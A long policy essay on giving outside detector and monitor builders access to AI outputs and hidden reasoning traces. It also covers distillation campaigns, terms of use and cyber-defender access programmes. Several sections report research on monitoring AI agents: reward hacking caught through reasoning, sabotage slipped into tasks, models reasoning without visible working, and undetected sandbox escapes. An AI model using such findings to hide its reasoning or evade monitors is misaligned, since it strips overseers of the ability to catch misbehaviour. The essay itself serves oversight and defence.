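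The dilemma does apply to some collections. An attacker can use labelled fakes to train a private detector to practise against, and fakes that have already fooled people are more useful for this than routine output. For this reason, Chandra and colleagues restrict their dataset to verified detection researchers and people at research institutions. Samples from an unreleased generator also need some protection because attackers don't have that generator yet, although a leak would help them less once the product went on sale. In both cases, a developer has good reason to check who is asking and set conditions on use, but little reason to refuse every outside detector maker.

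## Hidden reasoning, terms of use and the fear of copying

A few hundred pictures would hardly help anyone copy an image generator. The copying objection is much stronger for a model's raw reasoning, also called its chain of thought, because rival developers can train on it. They want it more than any other model output, and so do people who build monitors.

### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

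Most monitors of AI agents are themselves language models. The monitor receives a record of what an agent did, such as the commands it ran and the files it opened, and scores how suspicious the record looks. If the score passes a threshold, software blocks the action or calls a person. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), such monitors typically review the agent's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them.

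Actions alone are often ambiguous. An agent that deletes a test file may be tidying up or hiding a failed test, and the command is the same in both cases. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) distinguishes honest mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies nobody approved. A monitor has to tell these apart, and the agent's reasoning often shows which one has occurred. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint position paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, called monitoring this reasoning a unique opportunity for oversight. It also warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may not last.

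Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known measurement of how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025). They used an older model, GPT-4o, to monitor a more capable model being trained on programming tasks. The stronger model had learned to pass the automatic tests without solving the problems. GPT-4o caught about 60% of this cheating when it saw only the model's actions, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. But the study measured only one kind of cheating, by a model that wrote about it quite openly.

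Arnav and colleagues got a more mixed result in *CoT Red-Handed* (2025), where models tried to slip sabotage into ordinary tasks. Reading the models' reasoning helped monitors detect subtle sabotage but made them worse at detecting more obvious sabotage. The best monitor scored reasoning and actions separately, then combined the scores.

GPT-4o, which anyone could buy access to, was weaker than the model it monitored. An outside builder can therefore get a good enough monitoring model without special access, but can't get the reasoning traces.

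### Why the traces may lose value

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report for the AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news account of the report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main numbers.

In one test, researchers asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model in the test. Monitors have less to read when a model can do more without writing anything down. Recent models are also better at controlling what they write when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.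 Nobody has figures on how often models control their writing this way in ordinary use.

In another test, researchers told models to try to escape a sandbox, a sealed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The researchers also used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated steps.

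OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. OpenAI measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control their written reasoning. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could improve the second. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

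The sandbox result makes the reasoning look more valuable, because monitors that see only a model's actions are becoming less effective. The mathematics result suggests that the reasoning will reveal less with each generation of models. If both trends continue, a duty to share traces would help most in the next few years, and a law that came five years from now might secure access to traces that are much less useful.

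### What customers can read now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw reasoning of the models they host, and all three charge for it anyway.

OpenAI gives customers a summary of a model's reasoning if they ask, and may require them to verify their organisation first. Anthropic's rules are stricter. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, customers get either a summary or an empty field, and the empty field is the default on Claude Fable 5.2 and other recent models. A different model writes the summary, so a monitor that reads it can check only what that other model included. On several models, a customer who asks Claude to set out its internal reasoning in the answer may get a refusal labelled "reasoning_extraction". Google's customers receive only the final output unless they switch on summaries, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*.

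Anthropic was more open in October 2025, when it still returned the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and invited customers with a rare need for the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact its sales team. So at least then, it thought case-by-case access was workable.

Customers often hold the raw trace but can't read it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google send the trace, or something derived from it, in encrypted form so that the customer's software can send it back at the next step and the model can continue where it stopped. xAI's *Model Capabilities* also lists encrypted reasoning for Grok. A bank that runs Claude agents and hires an outside firm to monitor them can pass on the commands, the answers and encrypted text that the firm can't read.

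Other models show their raw reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* returns the chain of thought alongside the answer. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also produce readable raw reasoning, but its hosted models "will not offer this feature for the time being", according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Someone building a monitor can develop and test it on these open models, but needs at least some traces from a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 to find out whether it works there too.

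OpenAI explained why it hides its models' reasoning in September 2024, when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the reasoning. On monitoring, it argued that reasoning is useful for oversight only if the model can write freely, so it didn't want to train the model to reason politely or show customers the unpolished reasoning. Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as the purpose of summaries in its documentation, and says that leaving the reasoning field empty lets answers start sooner.

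Most of these are reasons to hide the text from the public. A vetted monitor builder can cope with rude or confused reasoning and puts no pressure on a developer to clean it up. Only the concern about competitive advantage still applies to defenders, because a trace is as useful to them for copying a model as it is to anyone else.

### How distillation works

The copier starts with a list of prompts in the area it wants to improve, for example ten thousand programming tasks. It sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and stores the replies. It discards the replies it can show to be wrong, perhaps by running the code. Then it trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest one token at a time. Suppose *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the teacher's reply, and *q* is the probability the student gives to each token. Training lowers the sum

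−Σ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

The less likely the student was to write the teacher's next word, the larger the sum. Over many examples, the student learns to write like the teacher.

A model's reasoning is better training text than its answers. A student model trained on 17 × 24 = 408 learns one fact, but the working (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408) also shows it a method that works for 18 × 23. On a hard problem, the answer may be a single number after 10,000 tokens of planning, checking and abandoning dead ends, and the student model learns from all of them.

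The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, where the student tries a task many times and training rewards its better attempts. The teacher may supply the tasks or grade the attempts.

Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Fortune (2026) treated the dispute over Chinese copying partly as a question of where standard industry practice begins, and neither side disputes that the technique is ordinary.

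### The reported campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with the model. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, aimed at agentic coding and tool use. Moonshot AI had over 3.4 million, covering agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had about 150,000, some of which used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

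Anthropic was hiding its models' raw reasoning by then, but copiers still tried to obtain it. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces in a later phase. The reasoning a model writes afterwards may differ a lot from the reasoning it originally used, so hiding the original probably hinders copiers, but Anthropic gives no estimate of how much.

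Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and the companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

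In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies wrote that the six had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also said that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the data obtained this way.

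Some of the advisory's dates don't fit together. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The original R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list. DeepSeek kept updating R1 and V3, which may explain part of the mismatch. The dates are a reason to want better evidence for a word like "core", though they don't show that the accusation is false.

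China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026). By October, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, but neither its figures nor the agencies' disclosures measured how much distillation had contributed to China's AI sector (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026).

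Token counts can't show how much copying helped the accused companies. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges produced 2,000 tokens (an assumption), the total would be 300 million, or about one part in 50,000 of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it first trained V3. But while a model learns its general knowledge from those trillions of tokens, it can pick up a way of reasoning from surprisingly few. Measuring the effect properly would require training two versions of the same model, with and without the copied data, and only the accused companies could run that experiment.

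Measures against copying already affect defenders. Anthropic says fraudulent accounts most often exploited the pathways for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and it has tightened its checks on all three. The worry that a copier might pose as a defender is therefore real. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise developers to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. A new detector company might well use that much in its first week. If the developer wrongly suspected it of copying, the company would train its detector on altered text and might never find out.

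### How many traces is too many?

Among published experiments with small training sets, *s1* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) poses the biggest problem for the argument that developers should share traces. The team selected 1,000 questions for difficulty, variety and quality from a pool of 59,000, mostly in mathematics and science. It collected a reasoning trace for each from a Google model whose API showed its full reasoning at the time, then trained an open Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the 1,000 traces. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips.

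Before the training, the model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest. Afterwards it solved 15, or 17 when the researchers made it think for longer. A version trained on all 59,000 traces solved 16, and one trained on a random 1,000 of them solved only 11.

To measure the share of bad behaviour a monitor catches to within 5 percentage points, its builder needs about 250 traces of bad behaviour if the true share is around 80%. Measuring false alarms takes more traces. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of sessions would raise too many false alarms for an agent platform with a million sessions a day, so suppose the builder's target is 0.1%. Zero false alarms in 3,000 harmless traces would be good evidence that the rate is no higher than that, but measuring a rate of 0.1% to within about a third of its value takes roughly 40,000 harmless traces. For comparison, in 2025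 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a collection of about 11,000 agent transcripts for testing monitors.

| Collection | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Bad traces needed to measure a catch rate | 250 |
| *s1* training set | 1,000 |
| METR's transcripts for testing monitors | 11,000 |
| Harmless traces needed to measure a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 40,000 |
| DeepSeek's reported campaign against Claude | 150,000 |
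| DeepSeek's training set for distilling its own R1 into smaller models | 800,000 |
| Moonshot's reported campaign | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax's reported campaign | 13 million |

The units differ in a way that hurts the defenders' case, because an exchange is one request and one reply, while an agent transcript may contain dozens of exchanges. If METR's transcripts averaged 20 exchanges, they would contain more exchanges than DeepSeek's entire campaign. Bad behaviour is also rare. If an agent misbehaves in one session out of 1,000, someone has to review 250,000 sessions to find 250 bad ones.

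A cap on volume therefore can't answer the objection by itself. A cap low enough to have prevented *s1* would leave a monitor builder with too few outputs to measure false alarms. A cap on each account wouldn't stop the copiers either, because they spread 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, or about 670 each, which is less than many honest researchers use.

A cap on named defenders still has a lot in its favor. *s1* made an already capable model better at contest mathematics, which is far from reproducing Claude. Qwen had already seen a lot of mathematics, and the traces may mostly have taught it to use what it knew. When DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size on its 800,000 examples, that model solved about 73% of the contest problems. DeepSeek also used a different teacher, so not all of the gain came from volume. But MiniMax presumably collected 13 million exchanges because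 it expected to gain more from them than from a thousand. If a defender's 10,000 traces leaked, a rival would gain something, but much less than from the reported campaigns.

The content of the traces may matter more than their number. In *s1*, training on the chosen 1,000 examples worked much better than training on a random 1,000. A copier wants correct solutions to hard problems, while a monitor builder mostly wants traces of agents cheating, exceeding their instructions or making mistakes. A developer could search its own logs and hand over 250 bad cases, so that the builder wouldn't need the quarter of a million sessions. The harmless traces are riskier to share, because MiniMax was after just this kind of ordinary, successful coding work. The developer could choose easy tasks, which would make these traces somewhat less realistic, or keep them on its own machines.

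### What the terms of use allow

The fear of copying also affects detector builders, through the terms of use they accept when they open an account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict using outputs to train other models. The wording below is from 2025, and companies often revise their terms.

OpenAI's agreement for business customers bars them from using output to develop AI models that compete with its products. It makes an exception for models that mainly sort or classify data, provided they are "not distributed or made commercially available to third parties". The exception covers a school that trains a detector on GPT's essays for its own teachers, but not a company that sells the same detector to schools.

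The company could reply that it doesn't need the exception, because an essay detector doesn't compete with ChatGPT. That's a fair reading of the main rule. But OpenAI probably wouldn't have written an exception for classifiers if it thought they could never compete. It also offers its own moderation classifier, so a company that makes safety classifiers might well be competing with it. A careful lawyer would tell the company to get permission in writing.

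Anthropic's usage policy bars people from training an AI model on Claude's prompts and results without prior authorisation. A detector is an AI model, so the plain meaning covers it, whether or not it competes with anything. Anthropic's commercial terms seem to allow a detector, since they forbid customers "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Google tells users of the Gemini API not to "develop models that compete with the Services". Its wording leaves the most room for a detector sold commercially, because a detector doesn't do what the Gemini API does. But Google runs its own checker, SynthID Detector, and could argue that such a product competes with its services.

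So selling a detector is probably allowed under Google's terms, doubtful under OpenAI's and requires permission under Anthropic's. As far as the public record shows, none of the three has sued a detector company over this. But the uncertainty is a risk for the detector's builder, who may lose an account in the middle of a project or have to explain the risk to investors. An AI developer could remove the uncertainty at no cost by adding one sentence to its terms that allows anyone to train and sell a model that only estimates whether content is AI-made or unsafe. Such a model returns a score and can't write an essay or a program, so the permission would be of little use to someone trying to copy the developer's model.

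### Copyright, trade secrets and contract

Three bodies of law could apply when a developer shares its models' outputs, and they protect different things. People often combine them into a single claim that sharing would give away the developer's intellectual property.

Copyright gives developers the least protection. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that text a machine generates from a prompt alone has no human author and so no copyright. British law gives some protection to computer-generated works, but its scope is unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they have in an output to the customer. A developer would therefore struggle to win a copyright suit against a distiller over Claude's or GPT's answers, and would find it even harder to win one against a defender.

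Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it's secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it so. Answers that anyone can buy for a few cents aren't secret individually, but a large collection of them might be. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor's bot had collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. A US appeals court held that taking enough quotes to rebuild the secret database behind them could be improper, even though each quote was publicly available. Raw reasoning has a much stronger claim to protection than answers do, since developers encrypt it and refuse requests for it. But a company doesn't lose its trade secret by showing the information to a partner under a duty of confidence, as companies routinely do with suppliers. Trade secret law therefore justifies asking outside defenders for a confidentiality agreement,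 but not refusing them access.

In practice, developers rely mainly on their terms of use to prevent copying. A developer can close the account of a user who breaks the terms or sue for damages, but the terms don't bind a stranger who finds the collected outputs online. American courts also disagree about how far a company can use a contract to control copying that copyright law permits. In 2024, a federal judge in California threw out claims by X, the social network, against a firm that scraped its users' public posts, partly on the ground that copyright law overrode them. A company sued for breaking a ban on training on outputs might make the same argument.

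The reported campaigns also involved fraud, using false identities and resellers to get around a regional ban. A defender that applies under its own name commits no such fraud. The terms of use only record the developer's refusal and can't justify it, because the developer can waive them whenever it likes.

### Conditions on sharing

Developers and defenders have suggested several ways to share outputs or traces while limiting the risk of copying.

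A purpose limit is a contract term that lets the builder use the material only to train or test a monitor. It works well on an identifiable company with a reputation and assets, but not on a thief or a defender whose staff later join a rival. The limit is easier to enforce if it covers what the product does rather than what the builder intends, because a developer can check whether a tool returns only a score but can't check what someone meant to do with a folder of traces.

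Logging queries gives the developer a record of who took which outputs, and Anthropic traced the February campaigns partly through such records. The drawback for defenders is that the developer can read a red-teamer's logs and learn which weaknesses they are investigating before their report is ready. Logs also don't show what happens to outputs after they are downloaded. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, but could not recall the millions of replies already sent.

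Watermarks can help a developer find the source of a leak. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint signal from the mark, which a statistical test could detect even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A developer could give each defender a different mark and, if one showed up in a rival's model, know which defender's samples had leaked. It is far less certain that this would work for only a thousand traces mixed into a large training set. Watermarks could also make the samples less useful for building detectors, because a detector trained on them may learn the mark and then fail on the same model's unmarked output. Marked samples suit monitor builders better, because they aren't trying to recognise the model's style.

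The last option, and the most promising for raw reasoning, is for the developer to run the outsider's monitor on its own servers and release only the scores. If each score is a whole number from 0 to 99, it carries at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Scores for 10,000 traces would then take up about 8 kilobytes, which is too little to distill a model from. The traces themselves, at 10,000 tokens each, would fill about 400 megabytes.

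The same design could serve paying customers. The bank from earlier already holds its agents' reasoning in encrypted form, and the developer decrypts it at every step to continue the conversation. The developer could pass the decrypted text to a monitor chosen by the bank and send the bank the monitor's score. This would add some delay and computing costs, which the bank could pay.

A builder can't improve a monitor from scores alone, though, because someone has to read the cases it got wrong. That may mean reading a few hundred traces, which the developer could display in a locked-down environment that doesn't allow downloads. The EU's Code of Practice gives outside evaluators a similar claim to see reasoning traces, so developers that signed it have to arrange this kind of access anyway.

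The monitor's builder also takes risks. The developer gets a copy of the monitor and could, even unintentionally, train models that score well on it but behave no better. The builder also has to trust the developer to run the monitor on a fair sample of traces, not just the ones that look clean. A third party that both sides trust could hold the monitor and pick the sample, but somebody would have to pay for this.

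Hurel and colleagues rated theft through queries a medium risk. But raw traces, unlike ordinary outputs, are available from only one source, which strengthens the defender's claim to access and also makes a leak more dangerous. Running the monitor where the traces already are is the only arrangement considered here that addresses both the claim and the danger.

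## Early access for cyber defenders: Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

People who build detectors and monitors need material that a model has written. Cyber defenders mostly want the model to help them find software flaws before attackers do. The case for requiring developers to provide that help is normally weak because defenders can buy similar help from rivals. But in April 2026, Anthropic had a model that it believed was far better at finding and exploiting flaws than its other models. If no rival sold anything comparable, defenders had no substitute for a while.

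Defenders who want to prove that a flaw is serious often write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Attackers need the same program, so a developer can't easily train a model to be less useful to attackers without also making it less useful to defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both ended up controlling who may use their models' ability to write exploits.

### Anthropic's list

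On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, made up of seven large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and a nonprofit, the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The announcement mentioned a way to apply for Mythos Preview only for people who maintain open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse.

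Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those run out, partners pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners owed fairly little in return. They were to share information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements before getting access, and for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That figure is the closest Anthropic came to stating an entry criterion.

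Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. By May, the program let them use Anthropic's ordinary models for vulnerability research and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) without some of the safeguards against cyber misuse. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code for flaws, would run on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* noted that the tool was in public beta for business customers.

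In October, Anthropic rebuilt the Cyber Verification Program around three tiers that security teams apply for. Every tier includes a Mythos model, and Glasswing's members move into the Specialized Access tier. Six months earlier, Anthropic itself had decided who got access.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme started in February 2026 with an identity check, in which users photograph a government ID and a company called Persona processes it. Users who pass get fewer refusals when doing security work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after the Glasswing announcement, described plans to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code.

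Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI's approach differs from Anthropic's, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that anyone who wanted the best tools still had to apply separately.

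OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what each level of access allows. A user asks for a working exploit for a flaw that is already public. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a harmless version checker. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit, along with a vulnerable practice server to try it on. When the user then asks it to run the exploit against a live address, it refuses, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead. GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in which requests it would carry out, and OpenAI didn't intend it to be much more capable.

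In August OpenAI offered two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen requests before the model answers, while Daybreak Red adds the special cyber models. OpenAI tested the tiers on advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or getting past a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these for ordinary users and 2.0% for users in Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% in Red. A firm that tests its clients' defences could therefore qualify for Blue and gain almost nothing for that part of its work.

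Members of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber sign statements that their work is authorised, accept monitoring and stay within approved uses. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware key. Members may also lose the option of having OpenAI keep no record of their requests, which could be awkward for a security firm whose requests may describe unfixed vulnerabilities in a client's network.

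OpenAI acknowledges that a model with fewer safeguards is risky even with an honest user, because the model itself may do something nobody authorised. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained its next cyber model to stay within the scope a researcher sets. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that the model launched on 5 November, first to a small number of approved customers. By the end of the year, the two companies' approaches had become more similar, as Anthropic had opened an application process and OpenAI was initially limiting its strongest cyber model to a short list of customers.

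### Differential access

Before either programme began, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed the idea behind both in a May 2025 report. IAPS called it "differential access", which means shaping who can use AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. The report described three approaches, each stricter than the one before. Under Promote Access, developers spread lower-risk tools widely and help defenders adopt them. Under Manage Access, they admit vetted users and give more access to those they trust more. Under Deny by Default, they give access only to a few highly trusted defenders.

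In April, access to Mythos Preview was close to Deny by Default. Trusted Access for Cyber and the October version of the Cyber Verification Program are both examples of Manage Access. Both companies come closest to Promote Access with their scanning tools, such as the free scans that OpenAI had given more than 1,000 open-source projects by April.

Ee and Kraprayoon, who also worked on the 2025 report, think the companies have done too little of this last kind. *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) compares restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which buys time but cures nobody. Hospitals, port authorities and water utilities often run old systems and can't compete for security staff. Giving them a login and some credits won't help much unless somebody turns the model into a tool that fits their systems and sends engineers to install it. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for that work, because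 security vendors see little profit in such customers.

Early access gives defenders a short head start. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, note that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored close to Mythos on cyber benchmarks, within weeks of the Glasswing announcement. They estimate that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The head start protects people only if defenders find a flaw, report it, write a fix and get users to install it before attackers have a model that can find the same flaw.

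### Many flaws found, few fixed

On 22 May Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic relayed these results from its partners, and the Firefox comparison isn't controlled, since the code differed between versions and the effort may have too.

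Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It reported that the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real, and 62.4% to be both real and about as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75.

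In May, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted the flaws of every severity listed in Anthropic's records. Around the end of the summer, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws it has reported or is about to report. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | Nearly five months after launch |
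|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,550 |
| Fixed, on Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 |
| Fixed, in Anthropic's ledger | n/a | 202 |

Garrity couldn't reconcile the last two rows and suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger without enough review. Even on the more favourable count, maintainers fixed 324 flaws in roughly 15 weeks, or about 22 a week. The ledger listed 2,096 flaws that Anthropic had reported and nobody had confirmed as fixed. At 22 a week, those would take nearly two years to clear, even if no new reports came in. Anthropic forecasts that attackers will have models like Mythos well before then.

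Garrity also doubts Anthropic's figure for the share of findings that are real, by then 91.4%, because Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings and maintainers had fixed only 202. That comparison is weak evidence, since the withdrawn findings are about 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries, close to what a 91.4% success rate would predict. But most entries are still open, and more may turn out to be mistakes. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, got five reports from Mythos, and one was a real vulnerability. Five reports on one project are too few to contradict the overall rate, but they show that a maintainer may have to check several mistaken reports to find a real vulnerability.

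The doubts about severity are better founded. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% high or critical. Maintainers may have reason to play down flaws in their own code, but they also know which parts an attacker can reach. A count of serious flaws based on the model's own ratings, such as Anthropic's 6,202, is probably considerably too high.

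In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier, a well-known writer on security, called the data "fishy", objected to Anthropic's withholding the details, and denied that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic has a decent reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since they would help attackers. Schneier's claim about other models matters more to whether developers have a duty to give access, because if publicly available models find the same flaws, defenders lose little when a developer withholds its best one. However, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, which suggests that Mythos was ahead in carrying out attacks, at least in April.

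Patching has gone much faster where the people who receive the report own the code and have staff to fix it. In Claude Security's first three weeks, business customers used it with one of Anthropic's ordinary models to patch more than 2,100 flaws. OpenAI wrote in April that its scanner, Codex Security, had helped fix over 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws. But open-source maintainers are often volunteers. Several told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Delay also has drawbacks. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

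Finding more flaws doesn't help these maintainers unless they also get help fixing them. Anthropic first committed $100 million in credits, which partners can use to write patches as well as find flaws, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The $35 million fund for open-source software that Anthropic announced in August fits the problem better. A developer that accepts a duty to warn maintainers about flaws its model can exploit should expect to pay for some of the repairs.

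### Washington takes over the list

Until June 2026, the developers decided who got access to their models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government test their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards that Anthropic had just put on general sale. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

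Defenders lost access along with everyone else. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the EU was offered Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation but lost it within days.

The evidence behind the order looks thin. Officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and said the demonstration it saw had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic had reason to play the problem down. But O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had reviewed an analysis of the research by Amazon and found no risk that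 other public models don't also pose.

The legal basis was also new. Export law covers goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach a foreigner. For years the Commerce Department had advised that using software over the internet, without receiving a copy, was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites three published opinions that took this view. It also mentions a bill in Congress to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

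On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "trusted partners", a list of more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5, the safer model, remained unavailable. The same day OpenAI, which had talked in April of serving thousands of defenders, released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the government had approved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

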